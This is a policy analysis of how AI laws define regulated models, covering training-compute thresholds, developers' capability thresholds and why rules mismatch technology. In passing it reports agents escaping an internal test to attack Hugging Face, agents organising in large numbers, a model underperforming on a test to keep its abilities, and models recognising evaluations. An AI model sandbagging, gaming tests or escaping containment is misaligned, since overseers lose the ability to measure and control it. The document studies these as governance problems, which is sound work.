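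Wang and colleagues would have to show that regulators can identify a dangerous use early enough to prevent the harm. Dickinson would have to show that injured people can find out what an AI system did, prove fault and win compensation before many others suffer the same injury. The case against OpenAI may provide some evidence on Dickinson's point, since the court could have to decide how carefully a developer must contain agents that nobody told to attack.

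## What do training-compute thresholds catch and miss?

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties on general-purpose models mainly for those trained with the most computation, and the American laws on frontier models cover only such models. A compute threshold is easy to apply because anyone who knows a model's size and how much text it was trained on can estimate with one multiplication which of these laws cover it. It is harder to tell whether the threshold still identifies the models that legislators were worried about, and in December 2026 a leading developer gave a strong reason to doubt that it does.

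### How to estimate training compute

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer multiplies by every parameter, or learned weight, and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. Training compute, C, is therefore roughly

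C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Here are three cases:

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | Ordinary duties only | Not a frontier model |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
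| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic risk | Frontier model |

The 400-billion-parameter case is close to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train in 2024. Even the provider of the smallest model has some duties in Europe, because the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally treat a text-generating model as general-purpose once its training exceeds 10^23 FLOP.

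Many developers now use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, and N counts only those. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If every parameter had been active, training would have taken about 6 × 10^25 operations, and the EU would have presumed that the model posed a systemic risk.

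The formula estimates only the initial training run. California's SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. SB 53 counts every operation equally, however many bits it uses, unlike the American export score for chips. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore reach California's threshold for much less money, since chips usually do at least twice as many 8-bit operations per second.

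### Where the lines stand

| Rule | Line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | In force; the developer can contest the presumption |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026 | 10^26 | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Enacted |
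| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 2026 version | 10^26, adjustable by regulation | Before Congress; a sponsor outlined a revised version in November |
| Federal draft that David Sacks attributes to Anthropic | 10^25 | Circulating in Congress in October |

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to report training runs above that size to the government and set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The states kept the figure after the order was revoked. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* argues that none of these definitions has a strong technical basis.

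Unlike California's version, New York's originally applied only to models whose computing cost more than $100 million, and it also covered models distilled from larger ones. The March 2026 amendments removed both provisions to match California's wording. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing an approach based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

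Congress has yet to pass anything. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would place more duties on larger developers and require the very largest to hire licensed outside auditors. A Commerce Department official could change the compute threshold by regulation. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the November revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that trains its own successors.

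The EU can make exceptions to its compute threshold for individual models. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 operations can try to show that it is less capable than the most advanced models, and the Commission can place a model in the systemic-risk class even if its training used less compute. Californian regulators can't make either kind of exception, so their law covers a harmless model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations but not a dangerous one trained with 9 × 10^25.

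### How many models the lines catch

When negotiators agreed on the European threshold in December 2023, the Commission expected it to capture OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. No model on the market had reached 10^26 when Biden signed the order. The first was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, in February 2025. The Center for Data Innovation cites Epoch's projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, and objects that legislators had only a handful of models in mind. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also warned clients that more models will cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper and investment grows.

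The leading AI companies mostly keep their training compute secret, so nobody outside them knows how many models are above 10^26 now. Counts and projections depend heavily on outside estimates, some of which appear to have been much too high.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". Some took considerably less. According to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate how much computing Anthropic uses for training.

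McCandlish clarified in a reply that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training (cited in backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread). SB 53 also counts those stages, so these Claude models are not frontier models under California law.

The post gives no figures for individual models, and "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, notes that the claim is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above the threshold. Nesov had previously guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, but now thinks some took fewer than 10^26. A well-informed outsider had therefore probably overestimated the compute for some of these models by a factor of at least three, and wrongly placed them above the threshold.

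If Mythos or Fable did cross the compute threshold, Anthropic is still a frontier developer, because one large enough training run qualifies a company. But the law requires safety reports only for new frontier models and incident reports only for incidents involving frontier models, so neither duty covers the smaller Claude models. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, so the public has lost little so far, but a less forthcoming company could release equally capable models and publish nothing. McCandlish also blames reliance on the threshold for leaving the Hugging Face attack unregulated, although SB 53's narrow definition of an incident is a more likely reason.

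### Better algorithms

McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms rather than more computing. Changes to a model's design, training data or training procedure can produce the same ability with fewer operations. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, an ability that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order would have taken 10^25 about 27 months later, in early 2026.

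Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports a more extreme case. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the computation, roughly half of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. A run ten times larger, which cost around $4 million, beat every available open base model. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, so the larger run took about 1.6 × 10^24, a sixth of the European threshold and a sixtieth of the American one.

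Magic measured how well each model predicts text it has not seen, which is a good guide to ability but does not directly test how well the model does a job. The saving also varied with the text and the comparison model. It was 45-fold on research papers and 127-fold on mathematics compared with DeepSeek's model, but only 15-fold on mathematics compared with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

OpenAI provided less direct evidence in November, when it published the prediction errors of 13 of its models on its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the error, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. But these figures do not separate better algorithms from larger training runs, so they cannot show how much of the improvement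 a compute threshold would miss.

### Distillation and fine-tuning

Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. Suppose a developer already has the trillion-parameter model in the first table. Generating text takes only about two operations per parameter per token, because the model isn't being trained, so generating a trillion tokens takes 2 × 10^24 operations. The developer adds this text to other data and trains the 40-billion-parameter model on a total of 15 trillion tokens, which takes another 3.6 × 10^24. The total is 5.6 × 10^24, which is below every threshold. On a plain reading, SB 53 does not add the 1.2 × 10^26 operations used to train the large model, though the small one inherits some of its abilities. New York's original clause on distilled models was aimed at this case.

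If a developer shrinks its own frontier model directly, by removing parameters or storing them less precisely, the original training run probably still counts toward the threshold, because SB 53 includes compute used for material modifications to "a preceding foundation model".

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further, often for a narrow purpose. A small company could download an open model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and, with a thousandth as much computation, make it much better at finding software flaws. The result may be a frontier model under California law, but the company is not a frontier developer, because the definition requires it to have used that much computing power itself. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the company takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original computation, which here would be 4 × 10^25 operations.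 Both rules sensibly spare small firms from responsibility for a model that someone else built, but they can also leave nobody responsible for what the fine-tuning added.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from what succeeds, can make a model much more capable after its initial training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same prediction error after initial training, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts the operations used in reinforcement learning toward its threshold, so developers cannot get below the threshold just by moving operations there from initial training. They could train an equally capable model below the threshold only if reinforcement learning produced more ability per operation.

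The gain from reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for one proposed alternative to compute thresholds. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories voluntarily adopt limits based partly on a model's prediction error after initial training, and stay at each limit until they can monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls this error an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. A company bound by such a limit would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

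### Letting a model work for longer

No compute threshold covers what a model does after training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the AI Act, Biden's order and Britain's voluntary code and found that none covers inference compute.

One way to use inference compute is to let a model try again. Suppose it solves a hard problem in 2% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one in 100 succeeds is

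1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87.

For the 40-billion-parameter model, 100 attempts of 100,000 tokens each take about 8 × 10^17 operations, less than a millionth of the number used to train it. The method depends on being able to tell which attempt worked, which is easier for a break-in than for an essay because the attacker either gets access or doesn't.

Real attempts are not fully independent, and a model that lacks essential knowledge may fail every time. Developers can also train a model to reason at length before answering, or give it tools and a memory. Ansari suggests that an ability that needs 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model can work on the problem for longer. These numbers are illustrative, but a hundredfold reduction would take a model from the American threshold to well below the European one.

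Inference is also harder to regulate than training. A developer trains a model once, in a few large data centres, whereas thousands of customers run it and decide how long it runs on each task. If the weights are public, the developer may not know who is using the model. A threshold on inference would need to specify whose operations to add together and over what period.

### The case for counting compute

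In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds but concede that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They argue that regulators should use it only as an initial filter. They propose that exceeding the threshold should lead to notification, testing and risk assessment, and that the results should determine which precautions the developer has to take. They consider compute the best available measure for this initial filter because it correlates with ability, developers know it early, and outsiders can verify it.

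Magic's results support the correlation, but they also show how much algorithms can change it. The company trained four models with the same method, each using about ten times as much computation as the one before. Their error on private code, measured in bits per byte, fell from 0.246 to 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194. More computation still meant a better model when the method stayed the same. That relationship does not hold between developers who use different methods, and a law has to apply to all of them.

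Compute also does well on the criteria that SB 53 sets for revising its definitions. The Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer. A company about to rent thousands of chips for three months knows roughly how many operations it is buying, and it would find it much harder to dispute the number of chips and hours than the meaning of a safety test.

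However, nobody has yet checked the figures independently. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the European and American rules rely on developers' own reports. The surprise at McCandlish's post shows how far public estimates can be from the real figures when developers report little. Better verification is possible because large training runs need buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity, and cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long. Software has identified AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, although nobody has tested it systematically against customers who disguise their work.

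Whether a threshold works as a filter also depends on what happens when a model crosses it. The European threshold is close to the filter Heim and Koessler describe, because a developer can contest the presumption. California's is less like it, because a fixed set of duties applies only above the threshold. Those duties are mostly about disclosure, so they would be a fairly small burden on the developer of a harmless model. Missing a dangerous model may do great harm, which is a reason to set the threshold low. Bommasani and colleagues, who wrote for California before SB 53 passed, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised updating the number and replacing the measure if it stopped working.

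### Should the American line move to 10^25?

Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025 but described its threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish argues that the current threshold may miss highly capable models, and could miss more of them as AI does more of the research on algorithms. McCandlish still regards compute as important to AI development, but wants the rules to reflect what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research.

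David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected on 17 October to a draft federal bill that uses the lower threshold. Sacks, who attributes the draft to Anthropic, wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and harm start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

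The word "eventually" is fair. If 1.6 × 10^24 operations cost Magic about $4 million, 10^25 would cost about $25 million at the same rate, before salaries and failed experiments. A well-funded start-up can afford that now, and more will be able to as chips improve. Far fewer can afford 10^26, which would cost about $250 million. But better algorithms also let start-ups compete without approaching the threshold, as Magic has done.

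Whether a lower compute threshold would hurt start-ups depends mostly on the bill's other conditions. Anthropic's recommendation, as McCandlish describes it, is for large developers. In California, a company that crosses the threshold but has revenue below $500 million has only the lighter duties, so lowering the threshold there would not require a start-up to write and follow a full plan for catastrophic risk. The objection about start-ups would be much stronger if the federal draft had no revenue test. A start-up that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations and sells it in Europe already has to deal with the AI Act, so the American change would add to an existing burden.

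Sacks and others also suspect Anthropic's motives. Hashim and colleagues quote a November statement in which critics accuse the company of lobbying for self-serving regulation. McCandlish responds to this kind of suspicion by arguing that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and the law would cover more of its models. No one can check that comparison without figures from its competitors. A rule can also cover more of a large company's products and still hurt its small rivals more, since a compliance team that costs Anthropic very little might take up a noticeable part of a start-up's budget. That is a reason to examine the bill's duties closely, but it doesn't show that 10^26 is the right threshold.

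Erben and colleagues, European experts whose work Ansari summarises, recommend the opposite change for the AI Act, raising its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations and reviewing it periodically. If legislators adopted both proposals, Europe and America would swap thresholds. The proposals conflict less than they appear to, because they address different problems. The European category is meant for models as capable as the most advanced, and many models above 10^25 are now far behind those, whereas Anthropic is worried about capable models that the American threshold misses. But McCandlish's disclosure is evidence against raising the European threshold. If some of the best models of 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, they would no longer be presumed to pose a systemic risk under the higher threshold, and the Commission would have to designate them one by one.

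Lowering the American threshold would help only temporarily. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, an ability that takes 10^25 operations in December 2026 will take 10^24 by about March 2029. That could happen sooner if AI does more of the research.

California will probably consider the question first. The California Department of Technology's first recommendations to the Legislature are due by 1 January 2027, but it agreed to review only public comments that arrived before 1 June 2026, six months before McCandlish's post. The state's separate review of AI safety, published in November, proposes baseline standards for all AI companies. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the Legislature on that review's recommendations, starting in January. If the standards did apply to every developer, the compute threshold would matter less,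 but legislators would still have to decide which models need the closest scrutiny.

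## Can a law be triggered by what a model can do?

Training compute is only a proxy for ability, so an alternative is to test each model and base duties on what it can do. AI companies have tried this on themselves since September 2023, when Anthropic published the first safety framework. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have since adopted similar ones. The frameworks are voluntary, but they show how capability thresholds work in practice. A capability threshold is a described level of ability that requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches it.

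### Building a threshold

The leading companies all have a threshold for helping a novice make a biological weapon. To set this threshold, a developer starts with a route to harm. For example, someone with a science degree but no experience of dangerous pathogens wants to start an epidemic and asks a chatbot for the knowledge they lack. The developer then names the ability a model would need to help them, such as working out why a laboratory procedure failed. Next, it chooses a test, which might be a set of exam questions or a trial in which some novices use the model and others use only the internet, and decides what result counts as reaching the threshold. Finally, it attaches a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks answers about pathogens.

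Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, follows this method. Google looks for the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and sets each threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow one of them. It also sets an earlier alert level, in case a model improves between assessments.

The table compares the novice threshold in that framework with those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

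| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| Compared with | Not stated | Tools available in 2021 | No generative AI |
| How much help | Enough to "significantly help" them make or obtain, and use, a potentially catastrophic weapon | "Meaningful" help that enables them to create a known threat | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
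| What follows | Filters, access controls and security for the model's weights | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | A review of the remaining risk before release, and a recommended level of security |

None of these texts specifies what test result counts as reaching a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticizes OpenAI's threshold because it could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. In April 2026 Google added a lower threshold for "significant but not severe" harm, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes the company for not explaining the difference between "significant" and "severe".

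The choice of pass mark matters. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a key procedure with the internet alone, and 10% can with the model. The model has doubled their chances, but 90% still fail, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is significant help. A small trial also wouldn't measure these rates reliably. With 50 people in each group, the expected result is two or three successes against five, a gap that chance could easily produce. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, the developer would need more than 400 people in each group.

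Until October 2024, Anthropic specified its tests in advance. It stopped because fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. Since then it has had to argue from all the available evidence, which is more flexible but harder for an outsider to check.

### Which abilities the companies look for

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped evaluating persuasion under its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's recent models had already reached the "medium" level of risk for persuasion, and that the company added categories for models that could copy themselves or conceal their abilities. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its usage rules. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that the company had not even kept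 persuasion as a research subject.

That September Google did the opposite and added a threshold for "harmful manipulation". Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes its definition, which covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour "in identified high stakes contexts". Google still calls the threshold exploratory. The two companies were building similar models, so they probably disagree about which routes to harm are serious and how best to block them.

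Anthropic made larger changes in February 2026. Its earlier policy implied that it would pause development if it could not keep a model's risks acceptably low. It dropped this commitment, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, along with references to cyber operations, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold. Anthropic gave no reason for these removals. It also added sabotage by its own models to the policy and split chemical and biological weapons into known and novel kinds.

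Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Removing cyber operations therefore looks like a poor choice, although Anthropic's policy concerns catastrophes and the attack injured nobody.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) changed its threshold for novel weapons after three months. The February version covered models that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support to make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Since May, the threshold has covered models that can replace the few hundred specialists such a project would otherwise need, and the damage need only be comparable to COVID-19. Because the new threshold requires more ability but less damage, it is stricter for some models and looser for others.

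### Capability in existing law

The EU's AI Act already uses ability as a trigger, but its standard of "high-impact capabilities", in Article 3(64), rises as the most advanced models improve, whereas the companies describe a fixed level of ability. The Act's wording therefore allows a model to stop qualifying without becoming any safer. A model that can help a novice make a weapon in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2029, when it may be far behind the most advanced models. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations have high-impact capabilities, which keeps some older models in the category, but not those trained with less compute.

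Annex XIII lists the factors the European Commission must consider when it designates a model by its own decision. These include benchmarks and the ability to learn new tasks, but also the number of parameters, the training data and the kinds of input and output. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The annex sets no weights for these factors, so a developer cannot tell from test scores alone whether the Commission will designate its model.

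The EU's code of practice is closer to the company frameworks. Signatories agree to assess four named risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, so OpenAI has agreed to assess manipulation and Anthropic has agreed to assess nuclear weapons, though each company has stopped tracking that risk in its own framework. Both companies now keep a separate document for their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) published its version in May. It covers the code and California's SB 53, which lets large developers choose their own thresholds.

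The US government assessed some models before release in 2026 without publishing its criteria. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers had criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc". The government has reason to keep its test questions secret, since developers might train their models on them and some would contain dangerous information. But it could still publish the abilities it looks for, as the companies do. Otherwise developers can't tell what might delay a release, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat competitors alike.

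### Problems with testing

Showing that a model has an ability is much easier than showing that it lacks one, because a model may fail only when the tester asks badly. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low, but extra attempts can turn a rare success into a likely one. Google warns in its framework that other people may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than its own testers do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, only seven of which dealt with this problem.

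A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. If shown one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Meinke and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a multiplication test and access to a document. When the document said a high score would lead the developers to remove the model's ability to do arithmetic, the model's score fell from 99% to 34%.

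The multiplication experiment was artificial, and it doesn't show that any model has hidden an ability to help make weapons. But it matters for capability thresholds because they also attach consequences to a high score. In its current policy, Anthropic warns that models may get better at detecting and manipulating tests.

Tests also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic (2026) says its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can't use those tests to argue that the risk is low. Passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either, because knowing the answers is different from helping someone succeed in a laboratory. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

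Finally, a model's best performance can differ from its reliable performance. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people, based on questions that at least one model had got wrong. On a single try, the best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% correctly. When the researchers required consistent answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question, those five averaged 86%.

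Which figure matters depends on the route to harm. An attacker trying to break into a computer can see which attempt worked, so the relevant figure is the model's best attempt. A novice in a laboratory may not notice a wrong instruction until weeks of work have failed. A 20-step procedure in which nobody corrects mistakes succeeds about two times in three if each step has a 98% chance of being right, but only about one time in 20 if each has an 86% chance. A regulator who used the same kind of score for both dangers would underestimate the risk of break-ins or overestimate the risk from novices in laboratories.

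### Safeguards without proof

Companies have applied safeguards even when their tests were inconclusive. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, allowed the company to release a model if it was far enough below the capability thresholds or stronger safeguards were in place. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month, it could no longer show that the model was far enough below the threshold for biological and other weapons, so it applied the stronger safeguards.

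OpenAI made a similar decision two months later when it treated ChatGPT Agent as having "High" ability in biology as a precaution, according to NTI's *Risky Business*.

A later case shows how this can work when the doubt is justified. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" ability in its forthcoming model Astra. A model can reach this level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model during training and testing. On 1 September, after further tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. A law that applied only after someone had proved the ability would not have required these safeguards until more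 than three weeks after the first announcement.

Acting under uncertainty makes sense as long as safeguards cost much less than the harm they would prevent. If a $20 million safeguard would prevent a $10 billion attack, it is worth applying whenever the chance of such an attack is above 0.2%. Current tests can't show that the chance is lower than that.

The argument is weaker for the most demanding safeguards. Anthropic says it could afford its 2025 measures, but it cites a RAND report that calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing. Williams and Freund point out that a company that would have to pause or spend heavily after crossing a threshold has a reason not to admit crossing it. At present, that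 company also chooses the test and interprets the result.

### Abilities nobody listed

A deeper objection is that each threshold is based on a way of causing harm that somebody imagined, so developers have no reason to test for abilities that could cause harm in ways nobody thought of. Lists of dangerous microbial functions have the same limit.

The Hugging Face attack is a partial example. OpenAI had foreseen dangerous hacking and rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High for cyber ability. But its framework required safeguards at that level only before release, and required them during development as well only at the Critical level. The rule was suited to customers misusing a product, whereas these agents escaped from an internal test. OpenAI's tracked categories also didn't include large numbers of agents organising themselves, as about 1,200 did on a message board.

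The thresholds in the three companies' frameworks also omit harms that build up slowly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want independent auditors to examine risks such as addiction to AI and help with self-harm. These harms are at issue in the lawsuits over chatbots, but none of the thresholds covers them. The companies left them out deliberately because the frameworks concern catastrophes, and Anthropic says it deals with other risks through its usage policy and research. A legislature that copied the companies' lists into a general AI law would leave these harms out too.

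Defenders can reply that an ability missing from a rule is easy to add, but legislatures rarely move as fast as AI companies have. Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August, about a month after the attack. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

A capability threshold is also a more direct measure of risk than a compute threshold. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so they fall outside SB 53's definition of a frontier model, however capable they are. A test for help with weapons would apply to them as it would to larger models. This is a strong reason to prefer capability as the main trigger, even though today's tests are poor, because a compute threshold misses these models entirely.

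Revising a threshold after an incident is enough only if the first incident is survivable, as the Hugging Face attack was. An epidemic might not be. Companies can also remove commitments as quickly as they add them, as OpenAI did with persuasion and Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows why it matters who revises a definition. The company changed this one in February, April and July 2026, and says it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July it decided that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. It reasoned that a steady trend might continue instead of accelerating. That is a fair argument, but in February Anthropic had said it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold, and no outside body had to approve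 the new definition.

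## Why does the mismatch keep arising?

Defence officials, members of Congress, plant regulators and AI companies have all written rules that did not match what the technology could do. Six explanations are common, and each predicts a particular kind of mistake, so known cases can count for or against it.

| Explanation | Mistake it predicts | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
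| Drafters picture AI as a person | Rules about understanding, intent or selfhood | Britain's definition of an autonomous weapon | The limit on 40-bit keys |
| Rules take years to apply | Rules that fit at first and fail later | Weaker protection for email older than 180 days | Companion chatbots, on sale before the AI Act's first draft |
| Regulators need facts they can prove | Proxies that drift away from the danger | Export limits on computer speed | Electronic personhood for robots |
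| Companies fight costly rules | Strict rules for absent abilities, weak ones for products on sale | Lobbying over GPT-3 | SB 1047 |
| Legislators react to the last incident | Rules that fit one event and miss similar ones | The list of dangerous microbes | The ban on subliminal techniques |
| Abilities arrive in an unexpected order | Mistakes in both directions, including by experts | Detection of AI-written text | The legal status of broadband |

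### Picturing a machine as a person

*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence that policymakers and researchers picture AI differently. In the first of two surveys in 2019, 98 AI researchers judged whether six products were AI. Most said yes to Siri, licence-plate readers and software that compares police booking photos, and no to binoculars and a heat-sensing camera. Only the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, seriously divided them. Eighteen also wrote a definition of AI, and 72% of these definitions described AI as reasoning correctly or achieving a goal, without comparing it to people. In the second survey, about two-thirds of 86 researchers preferred this functional kind of definition when choosing from a ready-made list. Both results held when the team repeated the surveys with 108 and 44 researchers recruited through social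 media and its own contacts.

Krafft and colleagues then read 40 documents on AI policy and ethics from 2017 to 2019. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions they found, 57% compared AI with human thought or behaviour. In a simple word search, "human" appeared in 62% of the documents' definitions and 28% of the researchers'. They warn that definitions based on human likeness best suit hypothetical future systems, so regulators who use them may neglect systems already in use.

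These numbers are small, since 72% is only 13 of 18 definitions. The documents were also guidance, not statutes, and some came from companies and campaign groups. Legal definitions have also changed since then. Krafft and colleagues recommended a functional definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and Sun and colleagues found that most definitions in regulations and standards now derive from the OECD's work. Picturing AI as humanlike therefore explains the British doctrine of 2011 and the European Parliament's electronic persons much better than the definitions in recent AI laws.

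Fiction is one likely source of that picture. Krafft and colleagues cite a British survey by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal in which 155 of the 622 people who described AI equated it with robots. Most of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought the dominant stories about AI came from science fiction rather than the state of the technology. Governments also have their own stories about technology. In 2009 Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for a nation's shared visions of the future it will build with technology. They found that American officials had presented nuclear power as a danger for the state to contain, while South Korean officials presented it as a way to develop the nation. This helps explain why two governments might regulate the same machine differently, but it doesn't show which one has misjudged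 it.

Companies' advertising is another source of the mismatch. In 2021 the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's claims about its product and turns them into warnings. For example, someone who warns that cameras will soon read every worker's feelings is accepting the camera seller's claims. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel later complained that academics who criticize technology's harms tend to study fashionable inventions that few people use yet. The ban on inferring emotions at work is a partial counterexample, because its drafters cited the products' unreliability as a reason for it.

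### The years between a draft and a duty

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but a month before then, an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says one reason for the delay was to give companies the technical standards and guidelines they needed before the duties began.

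The first of the new dates falls eighty months after the proposal. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as one estimate for language models suggests, it will have halved ten times by then, to about a thousandth of the original amount.

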